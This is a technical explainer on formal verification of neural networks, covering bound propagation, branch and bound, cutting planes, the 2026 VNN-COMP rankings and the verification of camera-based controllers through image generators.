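Suppose a neuron's sum z lies between l and u, with l negative and u positive. The starting point is the same triangle that approximate star sets use. Its two lower sides are the ReLU curve itself, and its upper side joins the curve's two ends:

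ReLU(z) ≤ u(z - l) / (u - l)

Linear bound propagation keeps this upper line but replaces the two lower sides with a single line through the bend:

ReLU(z) ≥ αz, where α is any number from 0 to 1

Every slope in this range is safe because αz is at most 0 when z is negative and at most z when z is positive.

Keeping both lower sides would be more precise, but the number of combinations can double with each neuron. The small network from the first section, y = ReLU(x1 + x2) + ReLU(x1 - x2), would already have four lower limits on y: 0, x1 + x2, x1 - x2 and 2·x1. DeepPoly therefore keeps only one lower line per neuron, the one that encloses the smaller area. Its slope is 0 if u is no larger than -l and 1 otherwise.

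The engine then starts at the output and substitutes backwards until only the inputs are left:

1. The output is y = h1 + h2, the sum of the two ReLUs.
2. Both sums lie between -2 and 2, so each ReLU is at most 0.5z + 1. This gives y ≤ 0.5(x1 + x2) + 1 + 0.5(x1 - x2) + 1.
3. The x2 terms cancel, which leaves y ≤ x1 + 2.
4. Since x1 is at most 1, y is at most 3.

Singh and colleagues use the same two neurons in their example. The limit of 3 is better than the limit of 4 from boxes, but it still doesn't prove that y is at most 2.5.

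In a deeper network, the engine needs l and u for every neuron before it can draw the lines. It finds them by treating each neuron in turn as the output and substituting back to the inputs. It can bound the property in the same way. In the full DeepPoly example, which has a second hidden layer, one output lies between 1 and 5.5 and the other between 0 and 2. These ranges overlap, but substituting back from the difference between the outputs shows that the difference lies between 1 and 4, so the first output is always larger.

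### Optimised slopes

The α in α,β-CROWN stands for the slopes of the lower lines, which the engine adjusts to suit each problem. These slopes matter when a network subtracts a neuron's value or when the engine needs a lower limit. They do not affect the limit of 3 above, because y adds the two neurons, so the limit depends only on their upper lines.

For example, ReLU(x) - 0.5x is never negative for x between -1 and 1. Replacing the ReLU with its lower line αx gives (α - 0.5)x, which can be as low as -0.5 if the slope α is 0 or 1. A slope of 0.5, which DeepPoly's rule would never choose, makes the expression always 0 and proves the property.

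α,β-CROWN searches for good slopes by gradient ascent, which means repeatedly nudging all of them in the direction that improves the limit. People train networks in much the same way, but here the network's weights stay fixed. The engine can stop whenever it likes, since every slope from 0 to 1 gives a valid limit.

A linear programming solver could find the best limit that the triangles allow, but it is slow. *Beta-CROWN* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) compared the solver with optimising the slopes, using a photograph classifier with about 2.1 million weights. Both methods proved local robustness for 21.5% of the images, but the solver took 977 seconds per image and optimising the slopes took 5.5.

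### Branch and bound

If the limit for the whole input range is too loose, α,β-CROWN splits the problem. The full procedure goes roughly as follows:

1. Search for a counterexample with an attack, such as projected gradient descent. If the attack succeeds, the property is false and there is nothing to prove.
2. Compute a limit for the whole input range with optimised slopes.
3. If this does not prove the property, choose an unstable neuron and create one case with the neuron on and another with it off.
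4. Compute a limit for each case and discard the cases it proves.
5. Keep splitting the remaining cases until none are left, a counterexample appears, or the engine runs out of time or memory.

The limits also help the engine search for counterexamples. For the property "y is at most 1.5", the limit x1 + 2 is highest when x1 = 1, so the engine can run the network on an input such as (1, 0). The output is 2, which is more than 1.5, so the property is false.

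For "y is at most 2.5", there is no counterexample, and the engine has to split the problem into the same three cases as the mixed-integer solver: the first neuron off, both neurons on, and only the first on. With the first neuron off, the upper line for the second neuron gives y ≤ 0.5(x1 - x2) + 1, which is at most 2. The other two cases are linear, and y is at most 2 in both, which completes the proof.

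In larger networks, the choice of which neuron to split matters a lot. One common rule estimates how much each split would improve the limit and picks the neuron with the highest estimate. A newer rule, filtered smart branching, takes the few neurons with the highest estimates and computes the limits that splitting each one would give. Wang and colleagues tried both rules on 100 robustness properties of a small photograph classifier. With the newer rule, the average number of cases fell from about 510,000 to 208,000, and the share of properties unfinished after an hour fell from 6% to 3%.

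### Multipliers that keep track of the case

Splitting on a neuron adds a condition, such as "x1 + x2 is at most 0". Plain CROWN uses this condition to replace the ReLU with 0 but doesn't apply it when finding the highest value of the final formula, so the input that gives that value may violate the condition.

Suppose the small network's output were y + x2 instead of y. With the first neuron off, backward substitution gives:

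y + x2 ≤ 0.5·x1 + 0.5·x2 + 1

This is highest at (1, 1), where it equals 2. But x1 + x2 is 2 at that point, so the first neuron would be on, which this case excludes. β-CROWN, which Wang and colleagues introduced, corrects for this by subtracting β·(x1 + x2) from the right-hand side, where β ≥ 0. Inside the case, x1 + x2 is never positive, so the subtraction never lowers the right-hand side and the limit remains valid. With β = 0.5, the x terms cancel and the limit is 1, the true maximum.

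Each split neuron has its own multiplier, and the engine optimises the multipliers together with the slopes. Wang and colleagues used 20 steps of gradient ascent. They proved that the best slopes and multipliers give the same limit as a linear programming solver that includes the splits as constraints, as long as l and u stay fixed for every neuron.

The engine can also use the multipliers to detect cases that contain no inputs. If one neuron's sum is x1 and another's is x1 - 0.5, no input can turn the first off and the second on. Raising both multipliers together by β lowers the limit by 0.5β, so the engine can make the limit as low as it needs to discard the case. Plain CROWN cannot detect such contradictions, so branch and bound is incomplete with CROWN alone but complete for ReLU networks when the multipliers are added. In practice, the engine usually finishes or runs out of time long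 before it has split every unstable neuron.

### Thousands of cases at once

Linear bound propagation consists mostly of multiplying large tables of numbers, which graphics chips do well. In the experiments on the small photograph classifier, the engine took up to 1,024 cases at a time, split each in two and bounded all the new cases together. It processed about 1,800 cases per second on a graphics chip, compared with about 30 on a single processor core.

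Overall, the engine ran about twice as fast rather than 60 times as fast. It averaged 118 seconds per property on the graphics chip, with 3% of properties unfinished, and 249 seconds on one core, with 4% unfinished. Extra speed helps less when the number of cases grows exponentially. An older engine that used the same kind of branching with a linear programming solver averaged 2,368 seconds and left 36% unfinished, so much of the gain came from the method itself.

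### Cutting planes

Even with the best slopes and multipliers, enclosing each neuron separately allows combinations of outputs that the network can never produce. At the input (1, 0), both ReLUs in the small network output 1, but their upper lines allow both to output 1.5. A cutting plane is an extra linear inequality that excludes some of these impossible combinations and never excludes a real one. For the small network, the valid cut h1 + h2 ≤ 2 lowers the limit from 3 to 2 without any splitting. This cut is itself the final bound, but in a larger network a cut can link neurons in several layers and be only one part of a proof.

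General-purpose optimisation solvers are good at finding cuts but slow at bounding many cases. GCP-CROWN, introduced in *General Cutting Planes for Bound-Propagation-Based Neural Network Verification* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2022), therefore runs the commercial solver CPLEX on the CPU to find cuts while the GPU continues with branch and bound. The method adds each new cut to the GPU's calculation as it arrives, with its own multiplier.

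GCP-CROWN settled all 100 of the same properties, reducing the average number of cases from β-CROWN's roughly 208,000 to 2,581 and the average time from 118 seconds to 4. Most of the improvement in average time comes from three hard properties that β-CROWN had not finished after an hour each. Those three account for 108 of the 118 seconds. The cutting planes probably helped less on the easy properties, but a better engine is needed mainly for the hard ones.

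BICCOS, a newer method described in *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes* (2025), derives its cuts from cases that branch and bound has already proved. For example, if the engine has proved the property whenever neuron 5 is on and neuron 9 is off, it can add the inequality a5 - a9 ≤ 0, where each a is 1 if its neuron is on and 0 if it is off. This excludes that combination from the rest of the search. BICCOS needs no outside solver to find these cuts, and it works on networks that were too large for earlier cutting-plane methods.

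### Discarding inputs that are already proved

Every upper line depends on l and u, so better values would tighten everything that follows. But recomputing them for all neurons after each split takes too long, so Wang and colleagues computed most of them only once, at the start.

Zhou, Chavez and colleagues (2025), in *Clip-and-Verify*, found a cheaper way to improve them. Even when a limit fails to prove a property for the whole input range, it often proves it for part of that range. The engine can cut this part off and draw tighter lines for the rest. Applied by hand to the small network, the idea finishes the proof without any splitting:

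1. The first limit was y ≤ x1 + 2. It already proves "y is at most 2.5" for every input where x1 is at most 0.5.
2. The engine only has to consider x1 between 0.5 and 1. Both sums now lie between -0.5 and 2.
3. The upper line for each ReLU becomes 0.8z + 0.4, which gives y ≤ 1.6·x1 + 0.8.
4. This is at most 2.4.

The engine can do the same with the conditions from splitting on neurons. Relaxed clipping, the simpler version of the method, shrinks the box of inputs and recalculates every neuron's range from stored formulas. In one network, this took 0.3 seconds per case, compared with 10 seconds for a full recalculation. Complete clipping uses the conditions directly to tighten the range of each selected neuron, which is more precise but takes more computation.

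*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner et al., 2025) lists clipping as that year's main addition to α,β-CROWN. Complete clipping reduced the total number of cases from 7.15 million to 1.53 million on the ACAS Xu properties, and from 142 million to 5.3 million on a benchmark about the stability of neural network controllers.

Examining fewer cases doesn't always shorten the running time. On the controller benchmark, complete clipping examined about a twelfth as many cases as the best version of relaxed clipping but was only 14 seconds faster (84 seconds versus 98). On a third benchmark, complete clipping examined slightly fewer cases than relaxed clipping but took more than twice as long.

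### How much each addition helped

Researchers have tested most of these methods on the same networks, so the results show progress over time. The table shows the share of 200 test images for which each method proved local robustness. The digit network has about 166,000 weights, and each pixel can change by up to 0.3. The photograph network is the one with 2.1 million weights, and each pixel can change by about 0.8% of its range.

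| Method | Digit network | Photograph network |
|---|---|---|
| CROWN | 1.0% | 21.5% |
| With optimised slopes | 14.0% | 21.5% |
| With branch and bound, no multipliers | 66.0% | 38.5% |
| With multipliers | 70.5% | 46.5% |
| With BICCOS cuts | 76.0% | 51.0% |
| With clipping as well | 76.0% | 51.5% |
| Images that an attack failed to break | 76.5% | 65.0% |

The first four rows come from Wang and colleagues, and the next two from Zhou and colleagues. When Zhou's group repeated the test with multipliers, they got 71.0% and 47.0%, so the two sets of results are close enough to compare.

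Branch and bound made by far the biggest difference on both networks. For the digit network, only one of the 200 images remains undecided, so there is little left to gain. For the photograph network, 27 images are still undecided. Some of these may have adversarial examples that the attack missed, and the rest are robust, but the engine cannot yet prove it.

### Splitting smooth functions

A ReLU has an obvious place to split, at zero, but smooth functions such as tanh and sigmoid do not. For a long time this limited the best methods to ReLU networks. GenBaB, which Ladner and colleagues list as a component of α,β-CROWN, extends branch and bound to general nonlinear functions. It can split a neuron at any point s, with one case for sums below s and another for sums above it. The function is less curved in each case, so two straight lines fit it better.

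Under DeepPoly's rules for tanh, for example, the upper and lower lines are about 1.65 apart everywhere if the sum lies between -2 and 2. Splitting at 0 reduces the gap to at most 0.82 in each half, and the lines meet at one end of each half.

### Learning from contradictions

NeuralSAT, from George Mason University, chooses cases differently, with a method borrowed from SAT solvers, programs that solve logic puzzles made of true-or-false variables. It treats each neuron's state as such a variable, true for on and false for off (Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer, 2023, *A DPLL(T) Framework for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*). It guesses the neurons' states one at a time and, after each guess, uses an over-approximation to check whether a counterexample is still possible.

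When a counterexample becomes impossible, SAT solvers look for the guesses that caused the contradiction and record a new rule, or clause, that forbids repeating them. For the small network and "y is at most 2.5", let A mean that the first neuron is on and B that the second is on. One possible run is:

1. The engine guesses "not A". The limit is 2, so there is no counterexample here, and it learns the clause "A".
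2. With A true, it guesses B. The limit is again 2, and it learns "not A or not B".
3. The two clauses together mean that B must be false, so no guess is necessary.
4. With A true and B false, the limit is 2 once more. No combination is left, and the property holds.

In such a small example, the engine examines the same three cases as branch and bound. Clauses are more useful when a contradiction follows many guesses but depends on only a few of them. If the engine has fixed ten neurons and just two of them caused the contradiction, the new clause rules out that pair of settings in every later case. Reluplex already used contradictions to undo several splits at once, but a learned clause stays in force for the rest of the search. NeuralSAT can also restart the search and keep its clauses, which helps if its first few guesses were poor.

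BICCOS cuts carry much the same information as clauses, so the two approaches have become more similar. For example, the inequality a5 - a9 ≤ 0 means "neuron 5 is off or neuron 9 is on". One practical difference is that NeuralSAT's developers run it on a wide range of competition benchmarks without tuning its settings, which would make it easier for an engineer to use on a new network.

### What still defeats these methods

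Large numbers of unstable neurons remain the main obstacle. Zhou and colleagues mention a network with 800 to 1,600 of them. In their fastest tests on hard control problems, the engine examined about 14,000 cases per second. At that speed, trying every on/off combination of just 25 unstable neurons would take about 40 minutes. The engine can verify a larger network only if its limits on the network's output settle most cases after a few splits.

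The number of weights is a poor predictor of how often this happens. In 2021, β-CROWN proved robustness for 79.3% of images on a digit network with about 2 million weights, close to the upper limit of 80.4% found by attacks. On another digit network with only about 150,000 weights, it proved robustness for 62.0%, against an upper limit of 82.0%. The allowed changes to the images differed between the two networks, and how each was trained probably matters too, since some training methods leave few neurons unstable.

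Wide input ranges make more neurons unstable and widen the gap between the lines that bound them. This is a particular problem for controllers, because engineers usually want a proof that covers every state the vehicle might be in. Zhou and colleagues tried to prove that a neural network controller keeps a simulated quadrotor drone, moving in only two dimensions, stable over a large range of states. Without clipping, α,β-CROWN had not finished after three days. With complete clipping, it needed about 22 hours and 1.1 billion cases, and a version with a larger range took 29 hours.

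Attention layers are hard for a different reason. They multiply together numbers that all depend on the input, and they use softmax, which involves exponentials and division. An engine has to enclose each of these operations between lines, and the errors add up. Zhou and colleagues tested a small vision transformer, an image classifier built from attention layers, with about 76,000 weights, fewer than half as many as the digit network in the table. Clipping halved the average time per proof but raised the share of proved properties only from 59% to 61%. The other 39% remained undecided, because the attack had found no counterexample to any of the properties.

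## Which engines solve the most problems?

α,β-CROWN solves the most problems in VNN-COMP, the field's annual contest. In July 2026 it settled 3,164 of the 3,373 questions in the main track, or 94%. A newcomer called vibecheck settled 3,108, although two researchers had built it in about two months with an AI tool that writes code. No other engine settled more than 80%.

### How the competition works

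Researchers and companies propose benchmarks, which are sets of related questions. Each question consists of a network, a property and a time limit. The teams that enter engines then vote. Benchmarks that at least half of the teams support go into the regular track, which decides the main ranking, and the others go into an extended track. The 2026 regular track had 24 benchmarks, on subjects including collision avoidance, power grids and malware.

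Every engine has to read the network from an ONNX file and the property from a VNN-LIB file, which describes what a counterexample would look like. If an engine returns "sat", it has found an input that fits the description, so the property is violated. If it returns "unsat", it reports having proved that no such input exists.

The organisers run all the engines on rented Amazon cloud machines. Each team chooses from three types of machine that cost about the same. In 2026, ten of the thirteen entries used a machine with a graphics chip and 32 virtual processors. The other three used one with 64 virtual processors and no graphics chip.

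Whoever proposes a benchmark sets its time limits. In the 2026 regular track, these limits ranged from 20 seconds per question for a small sentence classifier to an average of 20 minutes for an image classifier with 138 million weights. Finishing well within the limit earns no bonus.

A correct verdict earns 10 points, an undecided question earns nothing, and a wrong verdict loses 150 points. The organisers scale the points on each benchmark so that the engine with the most points scores 100. A negative total counts as zero. For example, α,β-CROWN settled 160 of 200 questions about photograph classifiers, more than any other engine, and scored 100, while PyRAT settled 119 and scored 74.4. With 24 benchmarks, the highest possible overall score is 2,400.

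This conversion gives every benchmark the same weight. Without it, the sentence classifier benchmark would dominate the ranking because it contains 1,080 questions, almost a third of the total. But a score of 100 means only that no other engine did better, and the winner may still have left many questions undecided.

The organisers also tightened their check of counterexamples in 2026. The input must lie exactly within the allowed range, and the output must break the rule when the organisers run the network themselves. If the output falls short of breaking the rule by no more than 0.0001, the engine keeps its points, but the counterexample does not count against engines that reported a proof. Two contradictory verdicts can therefore both earn points, which seems to have happened in an extended-track benchmark about adaptive cruise control. α,β-CROWN proved 34 of the 50 properties, while vibecheck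 and PyRAT each reported 17 violated. At least one property therefore received both verdicts, but none of the three engines lost points.

### The 2026 ranking

Ladner and colleagues report these results for the regular track:

| Engine | Score | Questions settled | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 2,344.0 | 3,164 | 94% |
| Vibecheck | 2,278.6 | 3,108 | 92% |
| PyRAT | 1,813.6 | 2,679 | 79% |
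| NeuralSAT | 1,725.5 | 2,637 | 78% |
| NNV | 1,149.5 | 1,991 | 59% |
| CORA | 1,055.5 | 1,776 | 53% |
| Bright | 1,000.5 | 2,048 | 61% |
| n2v | 984.5 | 1,677 | 50% |
| SuperSimple | 665.3 | 1,551 | 46% |
| ACT | 650.3 | 1,558 | 46% |
| nnenum | 489.3 | 1,378 | 41% |
| SobolBox | 450.8 | 559 | 17% |
| Agate | 0 | 254 | 8% |

α,β-CROWN scored 100 on 21 of the 24 benchmarks, and also on all six in the extended track. It lost the most ground on a benchmark of small vision transformers, where it proved 123 of 200 properties and ACT reported proofs of all 200. ACT's result would be remarkable if it is right, since it settled only a quarter of the questions about more conventional photograph classifiers. But the benchmark's designers had removed nearly all the violated properties they could find, so an engine that wrongly reported proofs there would probably escape a penalty. Leaving out ACT's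 result would not change the order of the top four.

Penalties did affect third place. NeuralSAT settled almost as many questions as PyRAT but scored zero on two benchmarks because of incorrect results. It would have finished ahead of PyRAT if the organisers had counted those results as undecided.

Agate, an early prototype by a single developer, scored nothing because a late bug made its counterexamples invalid. SobolBox only tests inputs and reports a property as proved when its search finds no violation. Its developer calls these verdicts "high-confidence but unsound". SobolBox still scored 100 on two benchmarks, because a correct guess earns as many points as a proof.

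Some benchmarks no longer distinguish between the good engines. Seven engines solved all 62 problems in one that Collins Aerospace proposed. It has three networks that use sensor readings to estimate how much longer an aircraft component will last. The networks have 400 to 800 inputs and up to 262,000 weights. Some properties require the estimate to stay nearly the same when a few readings change by up to 40%, and others require it to move in the right direction.

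### How far a simple engine gets

Konstantin Kaulen, one of the organisers, entered a basic engine, SuperSimple, to show how many problems are easy. It first looks for a counterexample with projected gradient descent. If it finds none, it uses CROWN to compute bounds on the network's outputs. If those bounds don't prove the property, it recomputes them with optimised slopes, and if that also fails, it stops without an answer. It never splits a problem into cases, and it ran without a graphics chip.

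SuperSimple still settled 46% of the questions. More than half of its correct answers came from the large sentence benchmark, and it settled 32% of the questions in the other 23 benchmarks.

The simpler engine was much better at finding violations than at proving properties. It found 1,007 violations, 85% as many as α,β-CROWN, including all 662 that any engine found for the sentence classifiers. But it proved only 544 properties, while α,β-CROWN proved 1,982. The more elaborate methods are therefore most useful when the property is true. An engineer who suspects that a network is faulty can often confirm this with a basic attack.

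Kaulen points out that a benchmark is of little use for measuring progress if SuperSimple can settle almost all of it. In one such benchmark, on networks that detect malware, SuperSimple settled 149 of the 150 questions, one more than vibecheck. The table shows how the engines' results diverge on harder benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Questions | α,β-CROWN | Vibecheck | PyRAT | NeuralSAT | SuperSimple |
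|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malware detection | 150 | 150 | 148 | 146 | 149 | 149 |
| Sentence classification | 1,080 | 1,080 | 1,080 | 1,047 | 963 | 823 |
| Photographs, 100 classes | 200 | 160 | 158 | 119 | 137 | 33 |
| Certified training | 60 | 38 | 33 | 16 | 20 | 11 |
| Stability of a drone controller | 80 | 80 | 80 | 8 | 0 | 0 |

The engines differ most on the drone benchmark, where they try to determine whether a neural network controller keeps a simulated quadrotor stable within a given set of states. The network has only six inputs and 275 weights, but only α,β-CROWN and vibecheck could prove any of the properties.

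### An engine written with Claude Code

Stanley Bak and Doug Wehbe of Stony Brook University built vibecheck with Claude Code, Anthropic's AI coding tool, mostly using the model Claude Opus 4.8. The name vibecheck refers to "vibe coding", in which a person describes what a program should do and has AI write most of the code.

Vibecheck combines methods that other engines already used, including zonotopes, star sets, mixed-integer programming and optimised slopes. It also has its own branch-and-bound program for graphics chips, which Bak and Wehbe describe as "maybe new". It finished 65 points behind α,β-CROWN and 465 ahead of PyRAT, with no penalties. Bak and Wehbe also worked on nnenum, an older engine that came eleventh.

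This suggests that building a competitive engine now takes much less work. A company that uses an unusual type of layer in its networks, for example, might now be able to build its own engine instead of waiting for researchers to support that layer. Developers still have to make sure that the engine is correct, which matters more when nobody has written the code by hand.

Vibecheck's success also depended on things a newcomer might not have. Bak has developed verifiers for years and helped write the competition's reports, so he knew which methods worked. The benchmarks from earlier years are public, so the AI could test its code on thousands of questions. An engine built this way could do well on familiar benchmarks and poorly on others.

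On the benchmarks that were new in 2026, Vibecheck settled 33 of the 60 certified-training questions, against 38 for α,β-CROWN, and 49 of the 50 about adaptive cruise control. It was further behind on the isomorphic ACAS Xu questions. This is some evidence that it handles new problems fairly well, though its gap to the winner seems larger on these benchmarks than on older ones.

### Where the engines still fail

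α,β-CROWN failed to settle 209 questions in the regular track correctly, and 207 of them involve networks that process or generate images. Nearly all of these networks have hundreds or thousands of inputs, so splitting the input range is of little help.

In the certified-training benchmark, Kaulen ran α,β-CROWN on six networks that classify small colour photographs. Certified training prepares a network so that engines can prove more about it afterwards. Kaulen tested 10,000 local robustness properties for each network, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per property. The engine ran out of time on 2,994 of the 60,000 properties, or 5%.

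The failures were concentrated in one wide network that had to withstand changes of about 0.8% to each pixel. α,β-CROWN left 14.3% of that network's properties undecided, compared with 6.6% for a narrower network trained for the same task. It proved that the wide network labels 60.3% of the photographs correctly despite any allowed change. The true figure could be as high as 74.6%, depending on the undecided cases, and a range that wide makes it hard for an engineer to choose between two networks.

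Kaulen then selected ten properties per network for the competition. Of these ten, α,β-CROWN had solved two in less than 10 seconds, two in 10 to 100 seconds, and three in 100 to 1,000 seconds, and had failed to solve the other three. In the competition, the engines had about six minutes for each property.

α,β-CROWN had the best result, 63.3%, which is lower than its 94% overall mostly because of how the questions were selected. It had already failed to solve 30% of them when it had almost three times as long. The benchmark is useful for comparing engines on hard questions, but the 5% figure is a better guide to how often α,β-CROWN fails on networks of this kind.

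### How fair is the ranking?

One criticism is that teams tune their engines to the benchmarks. Kaulen and colleagues reported in 2025 that NNV and PyRAT used different methods for different benchmarks. α,β-CROWN's developers publish a separate version for the competition and tell people to use the main version for anything else. An engineer with a new network and no expert help may therefore get worse results than the ranking suggests. NeuralSAT, however, runs without such tuning. Ladner and colleagues suggest reducing tuning in future competitions, but they have not yet changed the rules.

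The choice of questions could also favour one engine. α,β-CROWN's developers proposed or helped to propose seven of the 24 regular benchmarks. For three of these, they removed questions that a simple version of CROWN could prove. They said they did this to make the benchmarks more challenging.

Letting competitors propose benchmarks probably did not decide the ranking. α,β-CROWN scored 100 on each of the 17 benchmarks that others proposed. The only points it lost were on the seven from its own team, where it scored 644 and vibecheck scored 646. The certified-training questions were, if anything, unfavourable to α,β-CROWN, because other engines had a chance to solve the ones it had failed on. CORA's developers also gained little from proposing a benchmark, since seven other engines beat CORA on it.

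Several organisers also develop competing engines, including CORA, NNV, NeuralSAT and vibecheck. The organisers publish the benchmarks, result files and scoring programs, so outsiders can check the ranking. In 2026 they also released the software that runs the competition.

The results do not show how much the engines improve from year to year. The maximum score depends on the number of benchmarks, so scores from different years are not directly comparable. The 2025 competition had 16 regular benchmarks and a maximum of 1,600, so a score of 1,500 would have been close to the maximum that year but far below the 2026 maximum. An engine's rank is also hard to interpret. NeuralSAT came fourth in 2023 and second in 2024, according to its developers, Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer. It was second again in 2025, when seven engines were ranked, and fourth in 2026. The 2025 and 2026 reports list the same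 version of its code, so its rank may have dropped without the engine getting any worse.

PyRAT came third in both years, but it moved from a machine without a graphics chip to one that had one. Any improvement on a benchmark used in both competitions could therefore come partly from the hardware. Ladner and colleagues suggest adding scored benchmarks that stay the same every year, which would remove one of these uncertainties.

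### Why it can help to use several engines

A ranking by total score can hide which engines are best at which problems. König compared older engines in *Critically Assessing the State of the Art in Neural Network Verification*, using networks that classify handwritten digits and small photographs. The best engine depended on the network, the images and how much the images were allowed to change, both among engines that run on ordinary processors and among those that use graphics chips.

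In *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances*, Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues (2026) looked for the reasons by constructing questions with known answers and measuring several properties that make a question hard. The properties that caused difficulty differed from engine to engine.

The competition results are less clear on this point. α,β-CROWN settled at least as many questions as any other engine on almost every benchmark, so there are fewer questions left for the others to add than in König's comparison. But totals do not show whether two engines settled the same questions. On the photograph benchmark with 100 classes, for example, vibecheck proved 125 properties and α,β-CROWN proved 127, but some of vibecheck's 125 may be among those that α,β-CROWN left undecided.

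On a benchmark with 200 classes of photographs, vibecheck found 39 violations and α,β-CROWN found 38, so vibecheck found at least one that α,β-CROWN missed. If one engine runs out of time on an important property, it is therefore worth trying another before giving up or retraining the network.

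## Can engines verify networks that see through cameras?

Engines can verify some networks that take camera images as input, but so far only when the networks are small or the allowed images are very similar to each other. One obstacle is size, because a large network that takes detailed images has too many neurons and inputs for an engine to analyse. Better algorithms and faster computers help with size, but not with the second obstacle, which is that nobody knows how to define mathematically the set of images a camera might produce, such as every possible image of a runway.

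### No formula for a runway

An ACAS Xu network takes physical quantities as inputs, so an engineer can state directly that the other aircraft is between 1,500 and 1,800 feet away. This is harder with a camera network because its inputs are pixel brightnesses, and whether they show a runway depends on how thousands of them relate to each other.

*Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (Cai, Fan and Bak, 2024) gives the example of a rule that a network should recognise every image with a car 5 metres ahead. To check this, an engine would need a mathematical description of all such images, which vary with the look of the car, the weather and everything else on the road. The set of all images with a pedestrian is at least as hard to describe. A second network could decide which images count, but its mistakes would then be part of the definition.

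Most researchers use local robustness as a substitute, which lets each pixel of one photograph change by up to ε. This is precise and needs no definition of a runway. It covers sensor noise and slight changes in brightness or colour, but it misses much of what happens to a real camera.

Fog and glare change many pixels greatly. Even tiny camera motion can be a problem. If a white line on dark asphalt shifts by one pixel, some pixels go from black to white, the largest change possible, although the picture looks almost the same. A photograph of a different runway usually has very different pixel values from the original.

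A larger ε doesn't solve this. If brightness runs from 0 to 1 and ε is 0.5, the allowed range around every photograph includes the same plain grey image. The property would then require a network to label that image as both a stop sign and a speed limit sign, so no useful network could satisfy it.

### Replacing the camera with an image generator

The main alternative is to replace the camera with a second neural network that generates images. Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021), in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, did this for an aircraft taxiing down a runway. (The first author is Sydney Katz, while Guy Katz led the work on Reluplex.)

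The aircraft has a camera on its right wing. A small network called TinyTaxiNet uses each picture to estimate the aircraft's distance from the centreline, p, and its heading error, θ. The steering angle is then -0.74p - 0.44θ, which turns the aircraft back towards the centreline. If the estimates are badly wrong, the aircraft could leave the runway.

The researchers used a flight simulator to take 10,000 pictures along a 200-metre stretch of one runway, with the aircraft up to 11 metres from the centreline and up to 30 degrees off course. They cropped the pictures and shrank them to 8 by 16 grey pixels, the format that TinyTaxiNet takes. The rest of the method goes as follows:

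1. **Train a generator.** Katz and colleagues used a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which one network generates images while another learns to tell them from real ones. The generator's inputs are the aircraft's position, its heading and two "latent variables". These account for differences between pictures taken at the same position and heading, such as how much of a centreline dash is visible.
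2. **Simplify it.** Most engines could not handle the first generator's layers, so the researchers trained a plainer network to imitate it, with four hidden layers of 256 ReLU neurons.
3. **Join the two networks.** The generator's 128 output pixels become TinyTaxiNet's 128 inputs. The result is a single network that takes four numbers and needs no camera.
4. **Divide the range.** A grid of 128 by 128 cells covers all positions and headings. Each cell is about 17 cm wide and half a degree tall.
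5. **Bound the steering angle.** For each cell, an engine finds the lowest and highest angle for any position and heading in the cell and any values of the latent variables. The researchers used a modified DeepZ, which split the input ranges until the answer was accurate to 0.0001.

This helps with both obstacles. An engineer can state a range of positions and headings in numbers, and the engine has only four inputs to split instead of 128.

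Katz and colleagues combined these steering ranges with a model of the aircraft's motion and proved that the aircraft stays on the runway from any starting position between the edges, as long as its heading error is fairly small. The analysis was inconclusive when the aircraft started near an edge and pointed away from the centreline. In those cases, the aircraft probably has too little room to turn back.

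### What if the generator leaves images out?

The proof covers only images the generator can make, but the aircraft will use a real camera. This generator was trained on images of one stretch of one simulated runway, so there is no reason to expect it to produce rain or an unfamiliar skid mark.

Katz and colleagues also narrowed the set of images by cutting the range of the latent variables from between -1 and 1 to between -0.8 and 0.8, because values near the edges often gave flawed images. This removed 36% of the possible combinations. The cut was sensible, since a failure on an unrealistic image means little, but the proof no longer covers any realistic images in the part they removed.

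One reply is to measure how much the generator misses. For each training picture, Katz and colleagues searched for the closest image the generator could make. The test showed that another generator they had trained left out large parts of the centreline dashes. The generator they chose came much closer to the training pictures. In its worst match, the runway's edge line was at a slightly different angle than in the real picture.

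This test can't reveal conditions that the training pictures also lack. Even a close match may not be close enough, as adversarial examples show. A stronger approach would allow some pixel noise around every generated image. If the noise range were at least as large as the worst mismatch, the proof would cover every training picture. Katz and colleagues suggest this as future work, but it would make all 128 pixels inputs again.

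Cai and colleagues accept that safety with generated images does not guarantee safety in the real world, but argue that their method goes beyond simulations and tests. This seems fair, because a simulator also leaves out parts of the real world, and tests cover only some of the images the simulator can produce. A proof covers all the images the generator can produce, although the generator only approximates the simulator.

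Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) improved the generator in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*. Unlike a GAN's, its latent variables directly represent physical conditions such as lighting, so an engineer can say which conditions a proof covers.

They tested it on emergency braking, where a car with a front camera must stop before hitting a stationary obstacle. The images are 32 by 32 pixels and come from a driving simulator. On a similarity scale where 1 means identical, the new generator scored 0.823 on colour images it had not seen in training, against 0.489 for an earlier GAN. It also had about 130 times fewer weights and biases, which makes it easier to verify.

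Akinwande and colleagues divided the car's possible distances and speeds into 10,000 cells. With an earlier GAN that makes grey images, they proved that the car stops in time from every state in 6,536 cells and found a failure in each of the other 3,464. Cai and colleagues had left 3,868 cells undecided on the same problem. With the new colour generator, Akinwande and colleagues proved 4,677 cells safe and found failures in 3,498. They had not yet analysed nearly all of the remaining 1,825.

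Most of these failures occur where even full braking could not stop the car in time. Such cases make up roughly 32% of the range, which covers distances up to 60 metres and speeds up to 30 metres per second.

The proofs took a lot of computing time. The one for the grey version took 1,043 hours on a powerful graphics chip, for images with about a thousand pixels. Akinwande and colleagues point out that there is no formal guarantee that their generator matches the camera it replaces. They trained and tested it only on simulated images.

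### Calculating the effect of camera motion

For some changes, an engineer can calculate the new image directly, without a generator. Durand, Gariel and colleagues (2026) did this for camera motion in *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies*. A homography is the formula that relates two views of the same flat surface, such as a traffic sign or a runway. Some of the researchers work at Joby Aviation, which develops electric air taxis.

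Suppose a camera turns sideways by an angle ψ. The point now in the centre of the image was f·tan(ψ) pixels to one side before the turn, where f is the lens's focal length in pixels. If f is 1,000, a turn of one degree moves that point by about 17 pixels. Similar formulas give the old positions of all the other pixels.

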